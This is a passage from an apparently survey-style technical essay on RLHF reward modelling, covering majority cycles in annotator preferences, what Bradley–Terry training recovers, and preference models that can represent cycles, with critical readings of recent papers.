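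The argument does not depend much on some of these assumptions. Real people can have ties or cycles in their own preferences, but individual cycles would strengthen the case for majority cycles. Language models also produce some very poor responses, but the argument only requires a large number of reasonably good ones.

The bigger problem is that the theorem's cycles arise because small panels don't accurately represent the population of labelers. Under the Luce model, the probability that a random labeler prefers one response to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the weights as strengths, so the population has no majority cycles. If 60% of the population prefers one response to another, a panel of three will have the opposite majority 35% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 2% of the time. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, the cycles disappear as the panel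 grows.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences. This follows if the goal is to match the majority votes of a particular panel, but in the theorem's setting a Bradley–Terry reward model can match the preferences of the population exactly.

Real populations may still have cycles because a person's favourite response may help predict how they rank the others, which the Luce model rules out. In the three-group example, a person's favourite determines their whole ranking, since everyone who puts A first puts B second. Annotators who share a political outlook or a taste for brevity are likely to agree across many responses, and such groups can produce cycles however many people we ask. The theorem doesn't show how common these groups are.

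A cycle also doesn't rule out a best response. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with a probability of 51% to 53%. No reward model can represent all of these majorities, but one can still give the fourth response, the Condorcet winner, the highest score.

### Labels without a stable preference

The discussion so far has treated a label as evidence of what someone prefers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often have no opinion until asked, and then construct one from whatever is salient at the time. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, in which people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question months apart.

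One study looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets that use a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rate chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is. The study counted a person as inconsistent if two of their ratings of near-identical or similar content differed by at least 15 points.

In PRISM, this was true of 136 of 683 pairs of ratings, or 20%. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The rate for the median annotator was 56%. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless people with many repeated ratings were far more consistent than the rest, or the median leaves out people with no inconsistencies.

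In PluriHarms, 36% of the pairs were inconsistent, but this figure overstates the inconsistency because more than half of them involved prompts that differed in harmfulness. Among pairs of prompts with the same meaning, about 29% had ratings more than 15 points apart. In the most extreme case, someone rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether the less consistent annotators affect the overall result. Removing them from PluriHarms changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. According to the abstract, filtering also shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but in the detailed results this is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about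 6.6 points.

The filtered verdicts may not be better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent, because their ratings have little room to vary. This could partly explain why consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

These experiments used ratings, and people may be more consistent when they compare two responses side by side. A label that varies can also reflect a real but weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on that preference. They are concerned about people who have no preference at all, and about choices that depend on features a model shouldn't learn, such as wording or the order of presentation.

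Purely random labels make cycles harder to detect because they pull every preference towards 50%, but they don't change which side has the majority. If 30% of labels were coin tosses, a 60% preference would look like 57%, and detecting it would take about 310 labels instead of 150. Systematic errors can create a false cycle or hide a real one. In the three-group example, 60% of people prefer C to A. If a quarter of all annotators ignored the content and picked A because it was longer, C's share would fall to 45%, and the cycle would disappear from the data.

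More labels of the same kind would not fix this, because every new batch would contain the same bias. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving annotators a few repeated items, some with the wording or order changed. Developers could use the exact repeats to estimate how often people contradict themselves, as Birnbaum did with lotteries, and the altered ones to estimate how much the presentation affects the choice.

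## What Bradley–Terry training finds when the data do not fit it

Developers can train a Bradley–Terry model on any set of comparisons, including one with a majority cycle. The model still gives every response a score, and the policy learns to produce whatever scores highest. When the data don't fit the model, the scores are a compromise between conflicting comparisons, and which response scores highest can depend on how often annotators compared each pair.

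### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Suppose a share p of annotators prefer one response to another, and the model predicts a share q. For each label, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that label. The average loss on this pair is therefore

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which we can rewrite as

[−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)] + [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

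The first bracket depends only on how divided the annotators are, so training can't reduce it. The second is the KL divergence between the true and the predicted preference, and it is zero only if q = p. Averaging over all pairs gives the main result of *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026). With unlimited labels, training projects the true preference function onto the set of Bradley–Terry models, meaning that it finds the model with the smallest average divergence from that function, with each pair weighted by its share of the comparisons.

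Pukdee and colleagues checked the result on synthetic data with 16 items. They built two preference functions, one that followed a Bradley–Terry model exactly and one that did not but had the same model as its closest fit. As the number of labels rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted preferences fell to 2.8 percentage points for the first function but only to 6.6 points for the second, where some error would remain with any number of labels.

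Bradley–Terry fits the data exactly only if each response y can be assigned a positive number h(y) such that the odds of y beating y' are h(y)/h(y'). When the odds are multiplied around any loop of responses, these numbers cancel, so the model makes a loop of results and its reverse equally likely. No such numbers exist for the three-group example.

The model also fits exactly if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are statistically independent. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its share among winners to its share among losers. Suppose A makes up 50% of winners and 20% of losers, and C makes up 20% of winners and 50% of losers. Records in which A beats C and records in which C beats A then occur in the ratio 0.25 to 0.04, so p(A≻C) is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. A dataset without this independence can still fit the model, but only if some other dataset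 with the same preference function has it.

Developers can make winners and losers independent, for example by drawing every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one. The fit would then be exact, but the score would only measure which of the two models was more likely to have written a response. Independence usually fails when someone writes the winning response by editing the losing one, because each winner then resembles its own loser.

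### Why the scores follow the Borda ranking

At the best fit, a tiny change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged. For a response i, this first-order condition is

Σ w(i,j) × [p(i≻j) − q(i≻j)] = 0

where the sum runs over the other responses j, and w(i,j) is the number of comparisons between i and j. The model therefore predicts the right total number of wins for every response, although it can be wrong about each pair.

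If all pairs are compared equally often, the weights cancel, and each response's predicted average win rate equals its Borda average. A response's predicted win rate against the whole field, counting a match against itself as half a win, rises with its score. So ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda average.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for preference data from mixed sources, and they mention similar results by Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014). They assume unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a score for each response that can take any value. They also allow for regularisation, a small penalty on large scores that keeps the scores finite when a response wins all its comparisons.

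For the three groups, the best fit has scores of about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. It predicts p(A≻B) = 0.48, p(B≻C) = 0.58 and p(C≻A) = 0.43, where the true values are 0.65, 0.75 and 0.60. Each prediction is too low by 0.17, which reverses two of the three majorities. The errors are equal because the best fit matches each response's total wins, so any wins it misses against one opponent must be balanced by extra wins against the other.

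*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, not predict accurate probabilities. That standard is reasonable, but a model that doesn't fit the data can fail it too. The five voters' majority order is blue, red, green. With equal sampling, the fitted model ranks red first and predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, when it actually does so 40% of the time.

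Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Red wins with a total of seven head-to-head votes to blue's six. If two of blue's three supporters pretended to prefer green to red, red would drop to five votes and blue would win.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for things that can affect a label but are not inputs to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator applied, the day of the week, or a random lapse of judgement. Any of these can make the pooled preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model, and training then averages over the hidden context by the Borda rule.

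Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of value from the information and the other 20% gain ten. The average user gains 1.2 units, but 80% of labels favour the response without the information, so the reward model gives that response the higher score.

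Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because comparisons don't record how much each person cares. The Borda ranking does match the ranking by average value when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response, under mild conditions on that noise. The Pell Grant example breaks this assumption because only one of the responses divides people by income.

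They also trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half of the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They tested how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safety training. The model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, the one trained on the harmlessness half 4%, and the one trained on both 25%. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful response.

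This shows that mixing criteria without recording them can be harmful. It is weaker evidence for the Borda rule, because the theorem assumes unlimited labels on every pair.

### Changing which pairs are compared

When some pairs get more comparisons than others, the weights in the first-order condition no longer cancel. If annotators compare A with B 20% more often than they compare the other pairs in the three-group example, A overtakes B.

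Leaving out a pair altogether has a larger effect. Any response can then come first:

| Pair left out | Fitted ranking | Prediction for the missing pair | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B, A, C | – | – |
| A–C | A, B, C | p(A≻C) = 0.85 | 0.40 |
| A–B | B, C, A | p(B≻A) = 0.82 | 0.35 |
| B–C | C, A, B | p(C≻B) = 0.74 | 0.25 |

The two remaining pairs don't form a loop, so the reward model fits their comparisons perfectly. Testing it on new labels for the same two pairs would reveal no problem. A pair can easily be left out, for instance if a developer compares each version of a model with the one before it but never compares the latest with the first.

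The Borda result extends to one kind of unequal sampling. If developers draw both responses in every pair independently from the same source, the scores rank responses by their average win rate against responses from that source. This average depends on the source. If developers pick pairs in another way, such as favouring close contests, the scores may not correspond to any simple average.

Sampling also matters when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, but it then affects only how quickly the scores become accurate. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. Accuracy ranged from 74% for a dataset that emphasises safety to 82% for UltraFeedback itself. They attribute the gap to how well the training pairs covered the differences that mattered in the test and how far apart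 the learned scores were. The experiment provides little evidence about cyclic preferences because another reward model supplied the test labels.

### Copies of a response

Adding an exact copy of B to the three-group example makes A the Borda winner. A now beats two opponents 65% of the time, so its average rises from 0.525 to (0.65 + 0.65 + 0.40)/3 = 0.567. B beats its copy only half the time, so its average falls from 0.55 to (0.35 + 0.75 + 0.50)/3 = 0.533. Adding a copy of A instead would also put A ahead of B and C, with 0.517 against 0.483 for each of them.

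Real datasets can contain many near-identical responses, because a language model often gives similar answers to the same prompt. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines an algorithm as robust to approximate clones if adding a response very similar to an existing one changes the fitted scores only slightly. The paper proves that standard regularised Bradley–Terry training is not robust in this sense.

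Their remedy is to give each response a weight and multiply the loss on each pair by both responses' weights. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. In their illustration, three responses at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A fourth response, placed right next to one of the two with weight 0.375, takes over most of its neighbour's region. The new response gets a weight of 0.395 and its neighbour's drops to 0.025, while the other two weights hardly change.

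If an option is copied exactly, the original and the copy each get half of the original's weight. If A, B and C start with equal weights, the weighted averages stay at 0.533 for B and 0.517 for A after B is copied (counting an option's match against itself as one half), and B stays first.

Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard training, descriptions about romance had the highest average score at first, but descriptions about art had the highest after the researchers added near-copies. With the weights, adding the near-copies barely changed the averages. The researchers built this case to show the problem and don't claim to know how common it is in practice.

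The proof of robustness assumes enough comparisons of every pair, but in practice each generated response may appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single option. Their proof also assumes that texts close together in the space have similar value to each annotator. This assumption fails if two medical answers differ only in the dose.

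Even with the weights, the result still depends on the alternatives. The weights replace the developers' sample of opponents with an even spread over the chosen space, much of which may not correspond to any sensible response. A developer who wants to know how a response would do against typical output might prefer the original sample, including its near-copies.

### Scores that cannot vary freely

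The Borda result assumes that training can set each response's score separately. A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, which can produce worse errors. Suppose the score must be a fixed multiple of the response's length, and everyone prefers a medium response to a long one and a long one to a short one. With equal sampling, the best fit gives longer responses higher scores, because that gets two of the three pairs right. The long response then ranks first, although every annotator prefers the medium one.

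A score of this form can only rise or fall steadily with length, so it could not put the medium response first. But Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that training can fail even when a suitable score exists. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes their example, which has six responses and scores that are weighted sums of fixed features. Some weighted sum reproduces the whole majority ranking, but Bradley–Terry training reverses a pair of responses that every voter ranks the same way.

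*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result to polynomials of limited degree, so richer formulas don't necessarily help. Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction to each response's score and look for the smallest corrections that respect unanimous preferences and as many majorities as cycles allow. The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a developer can't use them on new text. Without the corrections, feature weights chosen only to keep them small may still break unanimous and majority preferences. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the feature weights for each comparison that they get wrong on their own, which makes the corrections larger. On a real dataset, the scores from these weights alone broke 16% fewer unanimous or majority preferences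 than ordinary training did.

Developers usually train the whole network, including its features, so these theorems about fixed features don't apply directly. How often large reward models reverse annotators' unanimous preferences is still an empirical question.

### When reward modelling finds the Condorcet winner

Reward models work well in practice, which is surprising if they so often get majorities wrong. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is because most pairs get only one label. They prove that if exactly one annotator judges every pair of responses to a prompt, reward modelling ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever one exists.

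This follows from the Borda result. With one label per pair, every entry of the observed preference matrix is 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score depends only on how many comparisons it won. Among n responses, a Condorcet winner has n − 1 wins and every other response has at most n − 2.

Some real data meet the condition. A dataset with two responses and one label per prompt meets it trivially, because the winner is the response the annotator picked. InstructGPT's method also meets it if one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, but the winner is then only that person's favourite.

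The introduction to *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* describes ordinary practice as collecting at most one label per pair, which is weaker than the theorem's condition. If one response wins its only comparison and another wins all three of its own, including one against the opponent the first response beat, then with regularisation the second gets the higher score. This happens even if every annotator would have preferred the first in a direct comparison.

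A larger problem is that the theorem concerns the winner according to the collected labels, which may not be the winner in the population. Suppose one of the five voters, chosen independently at random for each pair, judges that pair. Blue wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and red wins both with probability 1 × 0.4 = 0.40. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three colours get the same score. The theorem holds, but the reward model is more likely to rank red first than blue, even though blue is the population's Condorcet winner.

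Collecting more prompts doesn't fix this. Suppose 1,000 prompts all pose essentially the same choice between red, green and blue kinds of response, with one label per pair on each prompt. A network that memorised every label would rank red first on about 400 prompts and blue first on about 360. A network that treated the prompts alike would in effect be trained on 1,000 labels per pair. It would rank the three kinds by Borda score and put red first on every prompt, even though blue beats red in about 600 of the 1,000 labels comparing them.

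Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with majority preferences "largely incidental", since it comes from the cost of extra labels. They propose that developers who do collect several labels per pair replace them with a single label for the majority's choice before training. This requires enough labels on each pair to identify the majority. The fitted scores then rank responses by their number of majority wins, as the Copeland rule does. Blue gets two wins, red one and green none, so the method finds the Condorcet winner, blue. For the three groups, all three responses tie because each beats exactly one other.

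## Preference models that can represent cycles

A Bradley–Terry model can't represent a majority cycle because it gives each response a single score. The least restricted alternative predicts p(y≻y') directly from the text of both responses, without scores.

### Reading both responses at once

A pairwise classifier is a language model that takes a prompt and two responses as one input and outputs the probability that the first response is better. To compare summaries, Munos and colleagues told the model that it was an expert rater and asked it to output 1 or 2.

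This design allows cycles, but it doesn't guarantee that p(y≻y') and p(y'≻y) sum to one. A classifier might give A a 60% chance of being preferred when A comes first, and B a 55% chance when B comes first. Developers usually shuffle the order of the responses during training. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this helps, but that the output remains highly asymmetric. Running the classifier in both orders and averaging each response's two probabilities guarantees a sum of one. In the example, A's chance becomes (0.60 + 0.45)/2 = 0.525.

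The classifier also needs a separate run for every pair. A Bradley–Terry model can score 64 responses to a prompt in 64 runs, but a classifier needs 2,016 runs to compare them all, or 4,032 if it sees each pair in both orders.

The extra flexibility also means these models need more data. A preference matrix for ten responses has 45 independent entries, while a Bradley–Terry model has nine free scores. A network trained on many prompts doesn't have to estimate every entry from scratch, but it is less constrained than a Bradley–Terry model when labels are scarce. Comparing responses side by side can also make a model easier to mislead, as Tripathi and colleagues found when they made losing responses wordier or more assertive.

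### Replacing the score with a vector

Other models keep the efficiency of scoring each response separately but describe it with several numbers instead of one. Chen and Joachims proposed the blade–chest model in 2016 for competitive games. Each player has a "blade" vector for its strengths in attack and a "chest" vector for its weak points. The log-odds that a beats b, meaning the logarithm of p(a≻b)/p(b≻a), are

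s(a≻b) = blade(a)·chest(b) − blade(b)·chest(a)

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The logistic function turns s into a probability. Swapping a and b flips the sign of s, so the two probabilities always sum to one.

One number for the blade and one for the chest are enough for a cycle. These values reproduce the three-group example:

| Response | Blade | Chest |
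|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1.07 | 0.62 |
| C | −1.07 | −0.41 |

- A against B: 1 × 0.62 − (−1.07) × 0 = 0.62, so p(A≻B) = 0.65.
- B against C: (−1.07) × (−0.41) − (−1.07) × 0.62 = 1.10, so p(B≻C) = 0.75.
- C against A: (−1.07) × 0 − 1 × (−0.41) = 0.41, so p(C≻A) = 0.60.

If we plot each response as an arrow from the origin, with blade as the horizontal coordinate and chest as the vertical, s is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from the first to the second. A response therefore beats every response less than half a turn ahead of it. A is 150 degrees behind B, B is 51 degrees behind C, and C is 159 degrees behind A, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If every chest value is 1, s is the difference between the two blade values, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

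Fitting the blades and chests is a non-convex problem, so training can settle on a suboptimal solution. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) avoids this by assuming that the preference matrix is approximately low-rank, which roughly means that a few underlying factors explain most of it. The matrix can then be estimated with a convex program. Both methods learn about a player from its past matches, so neither can predict how a newly written response would compare with others.

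The General Preference Model by Zhang and colleagues computes the vectors from the text instead. A language model reads the prompt and one response and outputs a vector v with an even number of coordinates, between two and eight in their experiments. The score for a pair is

s(y≻y') = Σ λₗ × [v₂ₗ₋₁ v'₂ₗ − v₂ₗ v'₂ₗ₋₁]

where the sum runs over pairs of coordinates, and the weights λₗ, which are never negative, depend on the prompt. Apart from these weights, this is the blade–chest formula, with the odd coordinates as the blade and the even ones as the chest. Mathematicians call such a product skew-symmetric because swapping the responses reverses its sign. Each response needs only one run of the language model, and combining the vectors afterwards costs very little.

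Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2k coordinates can reproduce any preferences among 2k responses, as long as no probability is exactly 0 or 1. In practice they scale every vector to length one to keep training stable, which removes some of this flexibility. If the vectors have two coordinates and equal lengths, no score in a three-way cycle can exceed the sum of the other two. The three-group example exceeds this limit because 1.10 is more than 0.62 + 0.41, so representing it requires a second pair of coordinates.

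### Deciding by whatever stands out

*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* offers an explanation of why cycles might occur. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) argues that choices which look irrational may follow systematically from the options on offer, and that common models wrongly treat them as noise. In its model, people compare two items only on the features that stand out in that pair:

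s(a≻b) = Σ w_f × (a_f − b_f), summed over the salient features f

Here a_f is item a's value on feature f, and w_f is how much people care about it. One way to choose the salient features is to take those with the largest differences. Suppose only the single largest difference counts, and three responses have these values:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
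| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A beats B on accuracy, B beats C on clarity, and C beats A on brevity, because those are the features on which each pair differs most. If every weight is 1, each preference has a probability of 0.88. A person who added the three features with equal weight would be indifferent, because each response has a total of 3.

This model is easier to interpret than a learned vector. It also predicts that cycles will disappear when annotators have to consider every feature, which we can test. But someone has to supply the features and the rule for which ones stand out. This is manageable for products with a list of specifications, but harder for free text.

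### Splitting preferences into scores and cycles

The Hodge decomposition measures how cyclic preferences are, which a model that can represent cycles doesn't directly show. It splits the log-odds into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic part. *The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) credits the decomposition's use in ranking to Jiang and colleagues.

In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of responses. Strang and colleagues prove the converse, that log-odds with this property always fit a Bradley–Terry model. To find the scores, we can give one response a score of zero and add up the log-odds along a path from it to any other response. Every path gives the same total, so the scores are consistent.

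When the loops don't sum to zero, the decomposition finds the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds in squared error. If all n responses have been compared with each other, the solution is

score(i) = (1/n) × Σ s(i≻j)

and the cyclic part is whatever the score differences leave unexplained. For the three groups, the scores are 0.07 for A, 0.16 for B and −0.23 for C.

| Pair | Log-odds | Score difference | Cyclic part |
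|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.62 | −0.09 | 0.71 |
| B over C | 1.10 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.30 | 0.71 |

The log-odds around the loop sum to 2.12, and the cyclic part of each pair's log-odds is a third of that. The cyclic part accounts for 86% of the sum of squared log-odds.

The scores resemble Borda averages on a log-odds scale, which gives more weight to near-unanimous preferences. Going from 90% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to 92%. The scores are close to the fitted Bradley–Terry scores for the same example, but differ because Bradley–Terry training minimises a different error. The decomposition can't be applied to the five-voter example, because everyone prefers red to green and the log-odds are infinite.

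Preferences can have a nonzero cyclic part without forming a majority cycle. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. The majorities are transitive, but from the first two percentages Bradley–Terry would predict 69% for A over C. The decomposition therefore has a cyclic part of 0.14 on each pair, about a ninth of the total squared size. A majority cycle appears only when the cyclic part outweighs every score difference that opposes it.

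Sampling noise also produces a cyclic part, because estimated log-odds almost never sum to exactly zero around a cycle. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) addresses this by combining the decomposition with a prior that pulls the cyclic part towards zero unless the data support it. The fitted model gives a probability that weak or strong stochastic transitivity holds, rather than the yes or no of a test such as Toyoda's.

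The model can also attribute part of a cycle to recorded features of the pair being compared, such as how often each response appeared first. A feature of the individual responses, such as length, can't explain a cycle if it enters the model as a simple difference, because the differences sum to zero around the cycle.

Okahara and colleagues tried the model on simulated data and on two datasets on animal dominance. Human feedback would be harder, because it seldom contains complete loops. Without a complete loop, the data provide little information about the cyclic part, and the result depends mainly on the prior.

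### A model with both parts built in

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model builds such a split into a reward model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a General Preference Model's product to a difference of ordinary scores:

s(y≻y') = [r(y) − r(y')] + cyclic(y, y')

The same language model computes the score r and the vector for the cyclic term, so the hybrid also needs only one run per response.

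They add a separate score because the General Preference Model uses the same coordinates for general quality and for cycles. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and D beats all three. With two coordinates, D can beat them only if their arrows all lie within the half-turn ahead of D's. But arrows within half a turn have an order from first to last, so they can't form a cycle. The model therefore can't represent both the cycle and D's victories. With four coordinates, one pair can represent the cycle and the other can put D ahead. In the hybrid, a high score for D puts it ahead without the second pair.

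Huang and colleagues also claim that for any fixed number of coordinates, there is some cycle that the model can't represent together with a response that beats all its members. Their proof doesn't quite establish this, because it covers only one way of representing a cycle, which repeats the same circle in every pair of coordinates. A single pair could represent the same preferences, leaving the other coordinates free to represent a response that beats every member of the cycle.

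More complicated preferences can use up all the coordinates, though. If five responses are arranged in a ring and each beats the next two with the same probability, representing the preferences exactly takes four coordinates, and adding a response that beats all five raises that to six. The objection therefore holds for short vectors, but a developer could also meet it by making the vectors longer. The hybrid is itself a General Preference Model with one extra pair of coordinates, the second of which is the same for every response.

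The two parts are also not fully separate unless the vectors average to zero, because the cyclic term otherwise includes some of the overall ranking. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues measured an average of about (0.13, −0.51), and they acknowledge that the cyclic term may have picked up some of the ranking. So we can't use the size of this term to measure how cyclic people's preferences are. Subtracting the average vector from every response's vector and adding the removed ranking to r would separate the two parts more cleanly without changing any predictions.

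### Tests on constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on cycles they built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that contains several responses per prompt with AI-generated ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses that would form a cycle if a different attribute decided each pair. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on instruction following. They made one dataset for each combination of three attributes, which gave them four datasets with 216 to 363 instances each.

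Both kinds of model were trained on top of Gemma-2B-it, a small language model from Google. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly in all four datasets. The Bradley–Terry model scored 50.0% on one and between 61.6% and 62.9% on the others.

The abstract describes Bradley–Terry as no better than random guessing on these data, which is misleading for three of the four datasets. Any ranking of three responses gets at most two of the three preferences in a cycle right, so its score is at most 66.7%.

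The perfect scores show that the model can learn cycles when the labels contain them. They are weaker evidence that it would recognise cycles on new prompts, because the test pairs came from the same small datasets as the training pairs, and training ran for 50 epochs.

The labels also aren't evidence of how often people have such preferences, because no annotator made these choices and the researchers switched the deciding attribute from one pair to the next. The cycles also violate the triangle inequality as much as possible, so no group of people with consistent rankings could have produced them.

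Huang and colleagues built similar cycles from UltraFeedback and added a fourth response that beat the other three on every attribute used. Accuracy rose in two stages, from 50% to about 75% as the models learned which response was best, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid finished the first stage sooner than a General Preference Model with four coordinates and ended with higher accuracy. With two coordinates, the General Preference Model failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the argument about half-turns.

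### Gains on ordinary data

Both groups also trained their models on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a model prefers the better of two responses. Huang and colleagues also used RewardBench 2, where the model usually has to pick the best of four responses. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the best vector size each group tried.

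| Test and base model | Source | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.9 | 82.3 | – |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.6 | 91.9 | – |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | Huang and colleagues | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
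| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | Huang and colleagues | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

The largest gain in the table, 7.4 points for the General Preference Model on Gemma-2B, shrank to 1.2 points when Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison, mostly because the Bradley–Terry model scored almost five points higher. They divided its score differences by 0.1 in the training loss, as they did for the other models. The Bradley–Terry loss that Zhang and colleagues give for their cycle experiment has no such factor. This could explain the difference, although neither group tested it.

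The remaining gains are so small that they may partly reflect luck. Zhang and colleagues tried four vector sizes for the more complex models, while Bradley–Terry has only one, so choosing the best size on the test itself favours the complex models. Minor design changes also shift the hybrid's average by about as much as its advantage. Removing the requirement that vectors have length one raised the average by 0.6 points on Llama with four cyclic coordinates, and removing the prompt-dependent weights lowered it by 1.1 points on Gemma with two.

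Huang and colleagues emphasize the "Ties" part of RewardBench 2, where several answers are equally good and the model should prefer all of them to the wrong ones. On Llama, the hybrid scored 74.51% and both alternatives scored 73.53%. All reported scores on this part are multiples of 1/102, so the hybrid's lead appears to be a single item.

Even a reliable gain on these benchmarks wouldn't show that people's preferences are cyclic, because the benchmarks don't contain cycles. They sort the responses to each prompt into better and worse ones, so a perfect score function would get every item right. A model with vectors can still do better if its extra flexibility makes it easier to train or helps it generalise to new prompts. The higher win rates that both groups report for policies trained on these models don't show that preferences are cyclic either, and Zhang and colleagues found that their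 policies also tended to write longer responses.

To test whether representing cycles helps, researchers would need new human labels on all three pairs in many triples. In the three-group example, a model that reproduced the preference matrix would predict 67% of new labels correctly, and the fitted Bradley–Terry model would predict 50%. If a tenth of prompts were like this and the models did equally well on the rest, the overall gap would be 1.7 percentage points. That is about the size of the gains in the table, so overall accuracy couldn't distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would have to check whether the improvement came mainly from triples where repeated labels showed a cycle.

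## Preferences that judge decisions instead of outcomes

The preference models so far cover comparisons between finished responses. When researchers train robots or game-playing agents, people often compare short clips from a longer run instead. A clip can look good because of what happens in it or because of where it leads, and a choice model has to specify which one people judge. The models below differ in what they score, but they all apply the Bradley–Terry formula to a single score for each clip, so none of them can represent cyclic preferences.

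### Partial return and regret

The usual assumption, which *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* made in 2017, is that people add up the reward within each clip. This sum is called the partial return because the clip covers only part of a run:

p(clip 1 ≻ clip 2) = logistic(return of clip 1 − return of clip 2)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V(s) be the highest total reward that an agent can still collect from situation s. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

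regret = V(start) − [return + V(end)]

and the regret model is

p(clip 1 ≻ clip 2) = logistic(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

One example has two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall, and the clip stops just before a bad crash. In the second, the car starts out close to crashing but escapes with a scrape. Suppose the penalty is five points for a crash and one for a scrape, the first car can no longer avoid the crash, and the second could not have avoided the scrape.

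| | Approach to the wall | Escape with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Return within the clip | 0 | −1 |
| V(start) | 0 | −1 |
| V(end) | −5 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 5) = 5 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that 73% of people prefer the first clip, since it contains no damage. The regret model predicts that 99% prefer the second.

The models also differ when results depend on chance. The regret of an action is then V(s) − Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards. Suppose a $2 lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of paying $1 million. Buying it loses $1 on average, so its regret is $1 even in a clip where the ticket wins, whereas the partial-return model strongly favours that clip.

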